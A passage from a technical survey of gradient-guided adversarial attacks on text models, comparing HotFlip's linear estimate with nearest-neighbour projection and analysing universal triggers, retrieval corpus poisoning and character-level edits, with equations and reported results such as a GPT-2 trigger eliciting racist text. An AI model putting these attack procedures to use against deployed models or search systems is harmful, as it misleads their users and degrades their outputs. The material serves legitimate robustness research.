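One swap is often not enough, so a greedy search makes the best swap, runs the model forwards and backwards on the new text, and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker has made all $r$ permitted changes. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that a greedy search can miss changes that work only in combination, such as a double negative.

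HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ best edited texts at each step instead of one. It computes a gradient for each of them, scores the possible next edits, and keeps the best $b$ results. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the vectors of three successive changes, the sequence has the score

$$\nabla J(x_0)^{\top} v_1 + \nabla J(x_1)^{\top} v_2 + \nabla J(x_2)^{\top} v_3 .$$

The original text is $x_0$, the first change produces $x_1$, and the second produces $x_2$. Each gradient therefore reflects the edits already made. Beam search can keep a weaker first edit that leads to a stronger second one, but a beam of limited width can still discard it before trying the second edit.

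The translation paper by Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked candidates by the true loss before the next change plus the estimate for that change alone. For a third change, this is the true loss at $x_2$, which the search has already computed by running the model. This worked better than adding up estimates along the whole path.

*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured how much beam width matters when HotFlip is used to hide abusive comments from a character-level classifier. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many changes, so the table also gives the average without them. Times are relative to a beam of width 1.

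| Search | Swaps needed, all comments | Swaps needed, other 85% | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| HotFlip, width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |

For most comments, greedy search using the gradient worked nearly as well as a wider beam, which saved less than a tenth of a swap on average. The savings came mainly from repetitive comments. Across all comments, a beam of 5 cut the average number of swaps to a third of what greedy search needed, and it took only about 16% longer because it finished in fewer steps. Widening the beam from 5 to 10 doubled the time with almost no benefit.

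### How many model passes the estimate saves

For a text of $L$ characters, a search that measures the exact effect of every change needs on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes. HotFlip needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. The length of the text and the size of the alphabet don't affect the number of passes HotFlip needs, but they do affect how many scores the attacker has to compare.

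The Soweto sentence from the first section has 98 characters, counting spaces. With the 96-character alphabet that Gil and colleagues used, each position has 95 possible replacements, so there are $98 \times 95 = 9{,}310$ single substitutions. Testing them exactly means running the model once for each, while HotFlip scores all of them after one forward and one backward pass.

If the attacker may change 10% of the characters, $r$ is 9. With a beam of 10, HotFlip needs at most 90 forward and 90 backward passes. Exact testing at every step of the same search needs up to $90 \times 9{,}310$ forward passes, or about 838,000. Even if each backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, HotFlip needs about 3,000 times less computation.

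Word vocabularies make the difference larger. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked translation systems with a vocabulary of 40,000 words. A ten-word sentence has about 400,000 possible single swaps. With 300 coordinates per embedding, HotFlip scores them all in one matrix multiplication of about 120 million products. Michel and colleagues found that this takes no more computation than the step in which the model scores its possible output words.

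HotFlip can still be slow when one text has to work against many inputs. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) studied attacks on search systems that represent queries and passages as vectors. The attacker plants a passage that should rank highly for a group of queries. An earlier implementation computed a gradient for every pair of query and passage, and took about four hours on one graphics processor to write 50 tokens. Li and colleagues averaged the query vectors in each batch and computed one gradient for the average, which cut the time to 15 minutes. This loses little because similarity is a dot product, and the average of a passage's dot products with several queries equals its dot product with the average query.

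The fast method didn't weaken the attack much, but the attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. The test used questions answered from Wikipedia and ten passages from each method. Against a retriever called Contriever, at least one of the ten passages appeared in the top 20 results for 96.9% of test queries with the fast method and 97.2% with the slow one. Against DPR, a retriever trained on those same questions, the figures were only 2.9% and 1.3%.

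### Attacking characters

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their main test on AG's News, which contains news stories in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The classifier builds a vector for each word from its characters, then processes these vectors in order with an LSTM. They attacked 10% of the 7,600 test stories using beam search with a width of 10, and changed at most 10% of the characters. They did not allow a change to produce another word in the vocabulary, because a typo that spells a real word is more likely to change the meaning.

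The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories even when success required at least 0.9 confidence in the wrong category. When the required confidence was 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about four in a text as long as the Soweto sentence. Around 80% of its edits were substitutions, and it deleted characters twice as often as it inserted them. Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially when the required confidence was high.

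HotFlip also did much better than an attacker who could only try random character changes and observe the classifier's outputs, which shows that the gradient carries useful information about which swaps to make. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't run the exact search, so the comparison can't show how many successes the attacker loses by relying on estimates.

Crowd workers sorted the altered stories into the four categories almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71% compared with 87.49%. The edits affected the classifier more because it computes a vector for any string of characters, including misspellings, and a single edit can move that vector close to that of a different word. After "local" was changed to "loral", for instance, the nearest word was "moral".

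Character gradients exist only in models that take characters as input. BERT and Llama 2 take pieces of words, so Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues went back to measuring the true loss in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). To reduce the number of forward passes, they first tested each position in the text with a blank space, then tried the whole alphabet only at the few positions where the loss rose most. For the Soweto sentence, the first stage would take 197 forward passes per edit. On AG's News, the attack fooled BERT 98.5% of the time, with an average of 3.68 edits.

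### Attacking words

The same derivation applies when the tokens are words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested word swaps on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, under strict conditions meant to preserve meaning. The new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The attack also could not replace very common words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself. Under these conditions, it fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews (2%).

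One of the 41 is a review that begins "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The attack replaced "good" with "terrific". The review is still plainly negative, but the stronger word of praise changed the classifier's prediction.

Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report how many reviews the attack would have flipped without the conditions, so we can't tell how much of the 2% result is due to the classifier being hard to fool and how much to the shortage of permitted words. Other work suggests that the shortage matters. In an example from *AllenNLP Interpret*, HotFlip could use any word, and it changed "I would recommend it to anyone!" to "I would recommend it to inadequate!". This changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative, but the new sentence doesn't make sense.

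Michel and colleagues measured the trade-off in translation from French to English. Without restrictions, the attack replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") with "construisant" ("building") in one question. Across the test sentences, such swaps lowered an LSTM translator's score by 25.6%. The score is a measure of how many short character sequences the output shares with a reference translation. When each replacement had to be one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours, the score fell by only 15.2%. These restricted swaps could still change the meaning, as when "Pourquoi" became "interrogez" ("interrogate").

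## When do the two rules pick different tokens?

Nearest-neighbour projection and HotFlip use the same gradient and search the same vocabulary, but they can pick different tokens because only projection penalises distance from the current token. This penalty matters less as the step size grows, so the two rules agree when the step is large enough.

### Expanding the squared distance

Let $e$ be the current token's embedding, $g$ the gradient of the attacker's loss there, and $e'$ the embedding of a candidate. Projection looks for the $e'$ closest to $e - \alpha g$. The closest token also has the smallest squared distance, which expands to

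$$\|e' - (e - \alpha g)\|^2 = \|e'-e\|^2 + 2\alpha\,(e'-e)^{\top} g + \alpha^2\|g\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. Dividing the other two by $2\alpha$ gives the score that projection minimises:

$$(e'-e)^{\top} g \;+\; \frac{\|e'-e\|^2}{2\alpha} .$$

The first term is HotFlip's score, and the second is the distance penalty.

This expansion comes from research on sampling, where the aim is to draw random texts in proportion to how well they score. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022) derived it for discrete variables in general in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, and Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) derived it for word embeddings in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*. Both papers write the step as $\alpha/2$, so their constants differ from those above, and both turn the scores into probabilities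 instead of always taking the lowest. Du and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the sampler less likely to move far from the current token because the linear estimate is accurate only nearby.

### How long the step must be

The current token scores 0 under both rules. Suppose a candidate lies at distance $D$ and HotFlip predicts that it would lower the loss by $s$. Its projection score is $-s + D^2/(2\alpha)$, which is below 0 only if

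$$\alpha > \frac{D^2}{2s} .$$

In the earlier example, "dull" had a squared distance of 1.46 from "fine" and a predicted reduction of 1.20, so the threshold step size is 0.61. A step size of 0.2 therefore returned "fine", while 0.65 reached "dull". PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues that keeps a continuous copy, needed four steps of 0.2 for the same reason. While the gradient stays the same, several PEZ steps end at the same point as one long step, and three steps of 0.2 add up to 0.6, just below the threshold.

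The threshold depends on direction as well as distance. If $\theta$ is the angle between the candidate's displacement $e'-e$ and the downhill direction $-g$, then $s = D\,\|g\|\cos\theta$, and the condition becomes

$$\alpha\|g\| > \frac{D}{2\cos\theta} .$$

The left side is the length of the gradient step. Since a cosine is at most 1, a step shorter than half the distance to the closest other token can never change the token. Most tokens require a longer step. At an angle of 60 degrees, the step must be as long as the whole distance to the token, and with a cosine of 0.1 it must be five times that distance. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so low cosines should be common. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that its optimised embeddings all stayed closest to their original tokens, so projection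 returned the original text.

As the step size $\alpha$ grows, the token chosen by projection never gets closer to the current one, and its HotFlip score never gets worse. If the best HotFlip score beats the second best by $\delta$, and the best token is at distance $D^*$ from the current one, projection picks the same token as HotFlip for any $\alpha$ above $D^{*2}/(2\delta)$. Gupta, Mortagy and Pokutta (2020) proved a similar result for polytopes (solid shapes with flat sides) in *A Unifying Perspective on Descent Directions for Constrained Minimization and Switching Criteria*. Beyond some finite step size, the projection is exactly the corner with the lowest linear estimate, provided there is only one such corner.

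### Four tokens in a plane

Put the current token at (0, 0), with gradient (−1, 0), so that moving right lowers the loss. There are three candidates: A at (1, 0.5), B at (3, 4) and C at (−0.5, 0.2). For the true loss, take

$$L(x, y) = -x + 0.1\,(x^2 + y^2),$$

which has this gradient at the origin but curves upwards with distance. The lowest score in each column wins.

| | Current | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
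| Squared distance | 0 | 1.25 | 25 | 0.29 |
| HotFlip score | 0 | −1.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |
| Projection score, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0 | 0.56 | 28.25 | 0.86 |
| Projection score, $\alpha = 1$ | 0 | −0.38 | 9.50 | 0.65 |
| Projection score, $\alpha = 6$ | 0 | −0.90 | −0.92 | 0.52 |
| True change in loss | 0 | −0.875 | −0.50 | 0.53 |

HotFlip picks B, because B is farthest to the right. Projection keeps the current token until $\alpha = 0.625$, then picks A until $\alpha$ reaches about 5.94, and picks B after that. C is the closest of the three, at a distance of 0.54, but projection never picks it, because it lies in the uphill direction.

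A is the best token here. HotFlip's estimate of the loss at B is 2.5 too low because B is five units away, and most of that distance is sideways, where the gradient at the origin is zero but the loss still rises. Running the model on HotFlip's two best candidates would show that A has the lower loss, and practical attacks often include such a check.

Whether HotFlip's first choice, B, is right depends on how sharply the loss curves. If we replace 0.1 in the formula with $c/2$, so that $c$ measures the curvature, B changes the loss by $-3 + 12.5c$ and A changes it by $-1 + 0.625c$. B is therefore better only when $c$ is below about 0.168. In the table $c$ is 0.2, slightly above that threshold, so HotFlip chooses wrongly. The projection scores have the same form as these true changes, but with $1/\alpha$ in place of $c$, so projection with $\alpha = 1/c = 5$ would rank all the tokens by their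 true loss.

### Embedding length and the choice of distance

HotFlip tends to pick tokens whose embeddings lie far from the centre of the vocabulary's embeddings. The course notes *Lectures on optimization* (2026) explain this geometrically: a linear function on a convex set takes its minimum at a corner. Here the set is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing every embedding. A token strictly inside it can never be HotFlip's first choice, whichever way the gradient points.

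For example, a fourth candidate at (0.5, 0.5) would be inside the hull of the other tokens. If the gradient were (−1, −1), a gradient step of size 0.5 would land exactly on this token, but HotFlip would choose B, which scores −7 against the new token's −1. HotFlip's restriction to corners of the hull may matter less in a real model, because most points in a random cloud of 50,000 are corners when the space has hundreds of dimensions. Even so, a distant corner token can have a better HotFlip score than a nearby token that is more closely aligned with the downhill direction. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore shortlists tokens by the cosine between their displacement and the downhill direction, which is 0.89 for A and 0.6 for B, before considering their linear scores.

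Expanding the penalty shows how embedding length affects projection. After dropping terms that are the same for every candidate, projection minimises

$$e'^{\top} g \;-\; \frac{e'^{\top} e}{\alpha} \;+\; \frac{\|e'\|^2}{2\alpha} .$$

It therefore favours tokens with short embeddings that point the same way as the current one. If all embeddings have the same length, the last term drops out.

When embedding lengths differ, projection by cosine similarity need not approach HotFlip's choice. If we add 2 to the first coordinate of every token in the table and keep the same gradient, the current token is at (2, 0), A is at (3, 0.5) and B is at (5, 4). The displacements don't change, so HotFlip and Euclidean projection make the same choices as before. But a gradient step now ends at $(2+\alpha,\ 0)$, which points in the same direction as the current token, so projection by cosine keeps that token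 at every step size. With other gradients it can choose a different token, but after a very long step it chooses the one whose embedding points most nearly downhill, regardless of that embedding's length.

Using one-hot vectors removes most of the disagreement. Any two different one-hot vectors have a squared distance of 2, so the penalty is $1/\alpha$ for every token except the current one. Projection to the nearest one-hot vector therefore picks HotFlip's token if that token's predicted reduction exceeds $1/\alpha$, and otherwise keeps the current token. In the example, it could pick B or keep the current token, but never pick A. So the preference for A comes from the distances between embeddings, and it helps only if those distances indicate where the linear estimate is unreliable. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025), which steers a language model's output,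 also uses a penalty that is 0 for the current token and equal for all others.

The word-level version of HotFlip also limits distance, but with a cutoff instead of a penalty. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which for embeddings of length 1 means a distance of at most about 0.63 from the original. In the four-token example, a distance cutoff of 2 would exclude B, and HotFlip would pick A.

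### Which rule should need fewer steps?

Under either rule, each update needs one forward pass, one backward pass and one scan of the vocabulary. If neither method tests extra candidates, a large difference in speed must come from the number of updates. Wallace and colleagues reported that the linear rule converged faster, but there are geometric reasons to expect either result.

HotFlip does better when the loss is nearly linear over the distances between tokens. If the loss in the example were exactly $-x$, HotFlip would reach B, the best token, in one update. Projection with $\alpha = 1$ would move to A and stay there, because moving from A to B needs a step size above 4.06.

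HotFlip's choice of token also doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Multiplying $g$ by 10 multiplies every HotFlip score by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes a projection step ten times as long. A cross-entropy gradient tends to shrink during a search as the attack succeeds. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the target's probability, so its size falls from 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01 to 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9. A step size that changed tokens at first may therefore change none later. Dividing the gradient by its length would remove this problem, though the attacker would still have to choose how far to step.

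Projection also depends on the scale of the embeddings, while HotFlip does not. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that read it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The gradient halves and the displacements double, so HotFlip's scores stay the same, but the projection thresholds in the example rise fourfold, from 0.625 to 2.5 and from 5.94 to 23.75. Differences in scale may help explain why Wen and colleagues needed very different step sizes for different models when projecting after every step.

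Projection does better when the loss curves sharply. With the curved loss from the table, HotFlip moves to B, where the gradient is (−0.4, 0.8). From there it gives A and the original token the same score, −2. Whichever it picks, it then returns to B, so a search that accepts every swap without measuring the loss never converges. Projection with $\alpha = 1$ moves to A, the best token available, and stays there.

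A standard inequality gives a more general reason to expect projection to be safer. If the gradient changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, then

$$L(e') \le L(e) + (e'-e)^{\top} g + \frac{c}{2}\|e'-e\|^2 .$$

When $\alpha$ is no larger than $1/c$, the projection score is at least as high as the true change in loss. Projection moves only to a token with a score below 0, so every such move lowers the loss. HotFlip has no such guarantee. But nobody knows $c$ for a large network in advance, and it may be so high that a safe step is too short to reach any other token.

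Experiments with language models suggest that the linear estimate is often poor at the distances between tokens. Du and colleagues found that their sampler needed a distance penalty when it used the linear estimate to propose new words. Without one, the test that accepts or rejects each proposal would reject almost all of them, which they attribute to extremely large errors across the embedding space. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because the test also depends on how likely the sampler would be to reverse the change. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared predicted rankings with true changes in loss. Adding a penalty proportional to distance raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285, where 1 is perfect agreement.

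This evidence supports limiting distance, but not necessarily with the squared Euclidean penalty that projection applies. On GPT-2, Du and colleagues found that a few large deviations could dominate that penalty and lead the sampler to reject most proposals. Other distance measures worked better. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) starts from the same expansion but keeps only the gradient term, on the grounds that the full version behaves well only with very small steps.

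The number of tokens changed per update also affects speed. The projection score is a sum of one term per position, so a single gradient can be used to change every position at once, whereas the original HotFlip search makes one edit at a time. Du and colleagues benefited from this early in their runs, when the text was still random and their penalised rule changed several words together. Once sentences began to form, the rule proposed at most one change at a time, and about 15% of the time it proposed none. They then switched to a version that excludes the current word from the choices, so every proposal changes the text.

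Neither rule helps when the gradient at the current token carries no information. In their work on sampling, Zhang and colleagues give an example with two possible values, −1 and 1, and a function proportional to $\sin(\pi x/2)$. The function differs greatly between the two points, but its slope is zero at both, so HotFlip would score them equally and projected gradient descent would not move at any step size.

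## What did the 2019 comparison find?

Wallace and colleagues report faster convergence only in a footnote and a short appendix paragraph. Their search for universal triggers uses HotFlip's rule to propose tokens, then runs the model to choose among them. This extra step makes it harder to know what they compared.

### The trigger search

The attacker first decides how long the trigger should be. Longer triggers work better and shorter ones attract less attention. The search starts from filler: the word "the", repeated, or the letter "a" for models that read characters or pieces of words. Wallace and colleagues then repeat four steps, each time with a new batch of texts:

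1. Add the current trigger to every text in the batch and compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger token's embedding, averaging over the batch.
2. At each position, score the whole vocabulary with HotFlip's estimate and keep the $k$ best tokens as the candidate set.
3. At the leftmost position, try each candidate in turn, run the model to measure the true loss on the batch, and keep the $b$ best triggers.
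4. Move one position to the right, try that position's candidates in each of the triggers kept so far, again keep the best $b$, and continue to the end.

Here $b$ is the beam size. They applied the search to film reviews, to SNLI (pairs of sentences in which the first may imply or contradict the second), to SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and to the language model GPT-2.

| Task | Starting trigger | Candidates per position | Beam size |
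|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word by word | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| Film reviews, by character | "aaaa" | 20 | 3 |
| SNLI | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| SQuAD | "the", repeated around a fixed answer | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | six "a" tokens | 100 | 1 |

Most of the computation goes into the last two steps. For a three-word film-review trigger, each update needs one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, then $3 \times 20 = 60$ forward passes to test the candidates. For GPT-2, testing takes 600 forward passes. A ten-word SQuAD trigger with a two-word answer has eight free positions, so testing with a beam size of 5 takes $20 + 7 \times 100 = 720$ forward passes.

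Wallace and colleagues varied only the number of candidates, using five-word triggers and a beam size of 1, and found that testing more candidates greatly improved the attack. A wider beam made little difference for classifiers but helped substantially on SQuAD. They kept both the number of candidates and the beam size small because they had few GPUs, and they expected larger values to work better.

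The starting trigger had little effect on the results. Starting from the token closest to the average of all embeddings gave similar results, and random restarts ended at similar losses, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well. GPT-2 complicated the search because its tokens are pieces of words. After a token is replaced, the trigger's text may split into different tokens, so the search converts the trigger back to text and splits it again. With triggers this short, the new split rarely affected the search.

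### How well the triggers worked

On positive film reviews, the attack reduced accuracy to 46% with one word, 29.1% with the three-word trigger described earlier, and 13% with ten words. The trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Against a classifier built on ELMo, a made-up four-character word reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

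For SNLI, the attacker adds one word to the front of the second sentence. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two models and kept a third out of the search to see whether the triggers would transfer. On pairs where the first sentence implies the second (entailment), the three models averaged 89.94% accuracy. Adding "championship" reduced this to 0.55%, and adding "nobody" reduced it to 0.23%. The third model did no better than the two used in the search.

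The triggers were much less effective on contradictions. The best five lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

On SQuAD, a ten-word trigger containing "new york" made the model give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, compared with 16.9% when only "new york" was added. The GPT-2 trigger made the model produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and did the same in 58 of 100 samples from a model three times the size.

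These results show that the linearised search finds strong triggers, but SNLI entailment is an easy target that could make any search look strong. Without using gradients, Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly the training data associate them with the label "contradiction" and added the top ones to entailment pairs. Adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

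### The remark about projected gradient descent

The appendix describes the PGD version in three sentences. "Roughly following" Papernot and colleagues, it computes the gradient for each trigger token, takes "a small step" against it in continuous space, and finds the nearest token embedding by Euclidean distance, which is the basic loop of nearest-neighbour projection. Wallace and colleagues used the linear approximation in all their experiments because they found that it "converges faster than the projected gradient descent approach". They give no loss curve, step size, iteration count or final loss.

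The word "converges" is also ambiguous. Wallace and colleagues presumably mean that the loss fell sooner with the linear estimate. Both methods could still have ended at the same loss, or PGD at a lower one. If "converges" instead means that the trigger stops changing, a PGD search with too short a step converges at once, on the words it started with.

The step size alone could explain the result, since we can't tell from "small" whether the steps were long enough to reach other tokens. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether they tried several values.

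It is also unknown whether PGD tested several candidates per position. A nearest-neighbour search can return the 20 closest tokens as easily as the closest one, and the attacker could test them in the same way. If PGD used only the nearest token while the linear rule chose from 20 tested candidates, the comparison partly measured the benefit of testing, which Wallace and colleagues had found to be large.

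Whether speed is measured in updates or time matters for the same reason. Suppose a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. A PGD update without candidate testing then takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, while a linearised update on three-word triggers takes 63. The linear method could need a tenth as many updates and still take twice as long. If both methods tested 20 candidates, their updates would take about the same compute, so the choice of unit would no longer matter.

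Wallace and colleagues also don't name the task or model on which they compared the methods, or give the number of runs. Later results suggest that the choice of model could matter a great deal. Li, Liu and colleagues reran the linearised search on several kinds of classifier (*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, 2021). With embeddings learned from scratch, the search moved 100% of news stories to the target category for a convolutional network, 30% for an LSTM and 2% for a self-attention network.

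Li and colleagues also describe the linear estimate as more efficient than Behjati and colleagues' projection, but the advantage they mention, needing only one backward pass for all positions, applies to projection too. They state a stopping rule for their own variant of the search, while the 2019 paper doesn't state one for its comparison. Their variant makes at most ten updates and stops early if more than three pass without the loss falling.

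Behjati and colleagues' three-word trigger made an LSTM news classifier give nearly every story the same label, while the linearised search had a 30% success rate on an LSTM. These results are not directly comparable because the attacks targeted different categories, science and technology in one case and business in the other, and the networks differed. Wallace and colleagues call their own algorithm stronger than that of Behjati and colleagues, but do not report results for both on the same classifier.

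### Both rules on the same triggers in 2026

*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the 2026 paper on grammatical triggers, comes closest to giving the missing figures. It builds on the code that Wallace and colleagues released, and its baselines include nearest-neighbour projection with a small step. The table shows a film-review classifier's percentage accuracy with each trigger.

| How the attacker chose the trigger | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
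|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0 | 89.3 |
| By hand | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| Random words, selected by loss | 11.3 | 20.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour projection | 68.0 | 39.0 |
| Linearised search | 8.6 | 9.3 |

The linearised search beats projection by 59 points on positive reviews and 30 on negative ones. The random-word attack changes how to interpret these gaps, because it also beats projection by a wide margin without using a gradient. It draws words from the vocabulary, measures the loss and keeps the best. On positive reviews, projection even loses to "bad bad bad", the trigger chosen by hand.

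The projection attack did so much worse than random sampling that it probably had a handicap. Its steps may have been too short to reach useful words, or it may not have tested its candidates against the true loss as the random attack did. The paper gives neither a step size nor a number of candidates for the projection attack, so both explanations remain possible. In a further test without beam search, the linearised method reduced accuracy to 13.1% on positive reviews and 15.9% on negative reviews, compared with 14.6% and 21.3% for random sampling. So when the attacker measures the true loss, the gradient adds only about two to five points on this task, and most of the 59-point gap could come from testing candidates against that loss.

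These triggers were also easier to find than the ones from 2019, because the search could use sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded. For positive reviews, the linearised search found the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless". Random sampling would probably have done much worse without such words.

On SNLI the difference between the rules nearly vanishes. Each trigger here is a single word, and the figures are again percentage accuracies.

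| Correct label and target | No trigger | Random words | Projection | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 90.96 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Entailment to neutral | 90.96 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 79.53 | 66.72 | 66.69 | 66.08 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 79.53 | 66.08 | 66.02 | 59.55 |
| Neutral to entailment | 88.07 | 10.36 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
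| Neutral to contradiction | 88.07 | 3.52 | 0.51 | 2.63 |

The linearised search did better in three of the six settings and projection in two. In the other, both found "mars". The linearised search was 6.5 points ahead at turning contradictions into neutral pairs, and no other gap exceeded three points. In the last row, projection chose "cat" and the linearised search chose "cats", so at least here projection could move from its starting word to a strong trigger. Its poor result on film reviews therefore looks more like a problem of settings than a general failure.

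But SNLI is a weak test of a search method. With only one position to fill, an attacker can find the best trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary, and random sampling already comes close to the minimum accuracy for entailment pairs. The accuracies also count every wrong answer as a success, even one the attacker wasn't aiming for. "Mars" cuts accuracy on neutral pairs to 1.42% in a search meant to make the model answer "entailment". But the same word stops the model from answering "entailment" on almost all pairs where that answer is correct, so it probably pushes the neutral pairs towards "contradiction". Both searches therefore probably failed at their stated aim despite their almost perfect scores.

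These figures all measure the final triggers. A method that reached a given trigger after two updates would get the same score as one that took two hundred, so the study doesn't show that the linear estimate converges faster.

### Editing reviews at matched accuracy

HotFlip and projection can also edit existing texts, and *Elephant in the Room* compared them on this task. It adjusted each attack until it left a classifier with roughly the same accuracy, then compared the quality of the altered texts. The table shows attacks on short Yelp reviews, averaging 34 words, that lowered the accuracy of an LSTM with attention from 96.8% to between 72% and 78%. Word overlap is a BLEU score, which is 100 for an identical text. Similarity of meaning is the cosine between sentence embeddings, multiplied by 100.

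| Attack | Accuracy left | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of gradient, then nearest words | 72.7 | 2.7 | −33.6 |
| Gradient itself, then nearest words | 77.8 | 4.6 | −20.9 |
| DeepFool, then nearest words | 72.1 | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| Projection, one word at a time | 75.3 | 41.2 | −7.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3 | 80.0 | 38.1 |

The first three attacks replaced almost the whole review. The paper calls the output of the two simplest ones word salad, and concludes that mapping perturbed embeddings directly to words doesn't work for language. When the sign-based attack had lowered accuracy by just four points, to 93.0%, its word overlap had already fallen to 34.6, while HotFlip lowered accuracy to 92.5% with an overlap of 92.6.

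Part of this difference comes from how many words each attack may change. The experiments capped HotFlip at between one and seven replacements, while the first three attacks move every embedding in the review at once. Projection with one replacement at a time has an overlap of 41.2, far above the other projection attacks, so simultaneous edits account for much of the incoherent text. The remaining gap between 41.2 and HotFlip's 80.0 is better evidence of how the two methods differ in choosing words, although they also choose positions differently.

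A third automatic score compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the altered and original texts. Against a convolutional network, it fell by about 38 for each of the three simultaneous attacks and by 7.1 for HotFlip. But when DeepFool attacked a plain bidirectional LSTM, the score rose slightly above that of the original reviews, even though the word overlap was only 2.9. The paper treats such results as a sign that the automatic measures can be brittle.

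Nearness between embeddings is a poor guide to meaning. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found that "better" could count as the nearest neighbour of "worst" in the word2vec embeddings, since the two words occur in similar contexts. They used a different set of embeddings for their attack and took the original word's five nearest neighbours as possible replacements, alongside misspellings. Their white-box attack uses the gradient only to decide which words to change first. It then runs the classifier on each possible replacement and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. Since the attack never moves an embedding along the gradient, its success is not evidence of how fast gradient descent on embeddings converges.

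*Elephant in the Room* reports running times at the strongest of its three attack levels. HotFlip took 0.3 seconds per review on short Yelp reviews and 0.6 seconds on longer ones, which averaged 82 words. Projection with one replacement at a time took 1.2 and 13.8 seconds, or 4 and 23 times as long. These times include ordering the words by vulnerability and trying the replacements in turn, so the extra time may not come from the projection rule. The three simultaneous attacks are closer to the PGD method that Wallace and colleagues tried, but the paper doesn't time them. It also ran each of them for exactly five iterations and adjusted only the step size, so its results don't show how many iterations they needed.

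## When is the linear estimate wrong, and how is it corrected?

HotFlip's estimate is wrong when the loss curves between the old token and the new one. If $d = e' - e$ is the change in embedding, the true change in loss is

$$L(e') - L(e) = d^{\top} g + \tfrac12\, d^{\top} H d + \dots$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how the gradient changes from point to point. HotFlip keeps only the first term.

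### Distance and curvature

If the new token lies at distance $D$ from the old one along the unit vector $u$, the first term is $D\,u^{\top}g$ and the second is $\tfrac12 D^2\,u^{\top}Hu$. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the linear estimate but quadruples the second-order error. The table shows three tokens in the same direction, along which the loss has a slope of −0.5 and a curvature of 0.4.

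| Distance | HotFlip's estimate | Second-order term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 2.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 3.20 | 1.20 |

HotFlip chooses the farthest token, which is the only one that raises the loss.

Negative curvature causes the opposite error. The swap lowers the loss by more than HotFlip predicts, so a search that tries only the swaps with the best estimates may miss it.

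### Changing several tokens at once

When tokens change at two positions, $i$ and $j$, each change has its own first- and second-order terms, and the expansion gains one more:

$$d_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, d_j .$$

The block $H_{ij}$ describes how the gradient at position $i$ changes when the embedding at position $j$ changes. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label "so good" as negative. Changing "so" to "not" gives "not good", and changing "good" to "bad" gives "so bad". Either swap helps on its own, but together they give "not bad", which is mild praise. Measuring the effect of each swap separately wouldn't reveal this interaction, even if the measurements were exact.

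Changing 20 tokens together involves 190 pairs of changes whose interactions the linear estimate ignores. A search that makes one swap and then recomputes the gradient avoids this problem but progresses more slowly. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) attacks search systems that compare texts as vectors, and it changes several tokens per step. The attack was less successful when limited to one change per step, so in that case faster progress outweighed any errors from interactions.

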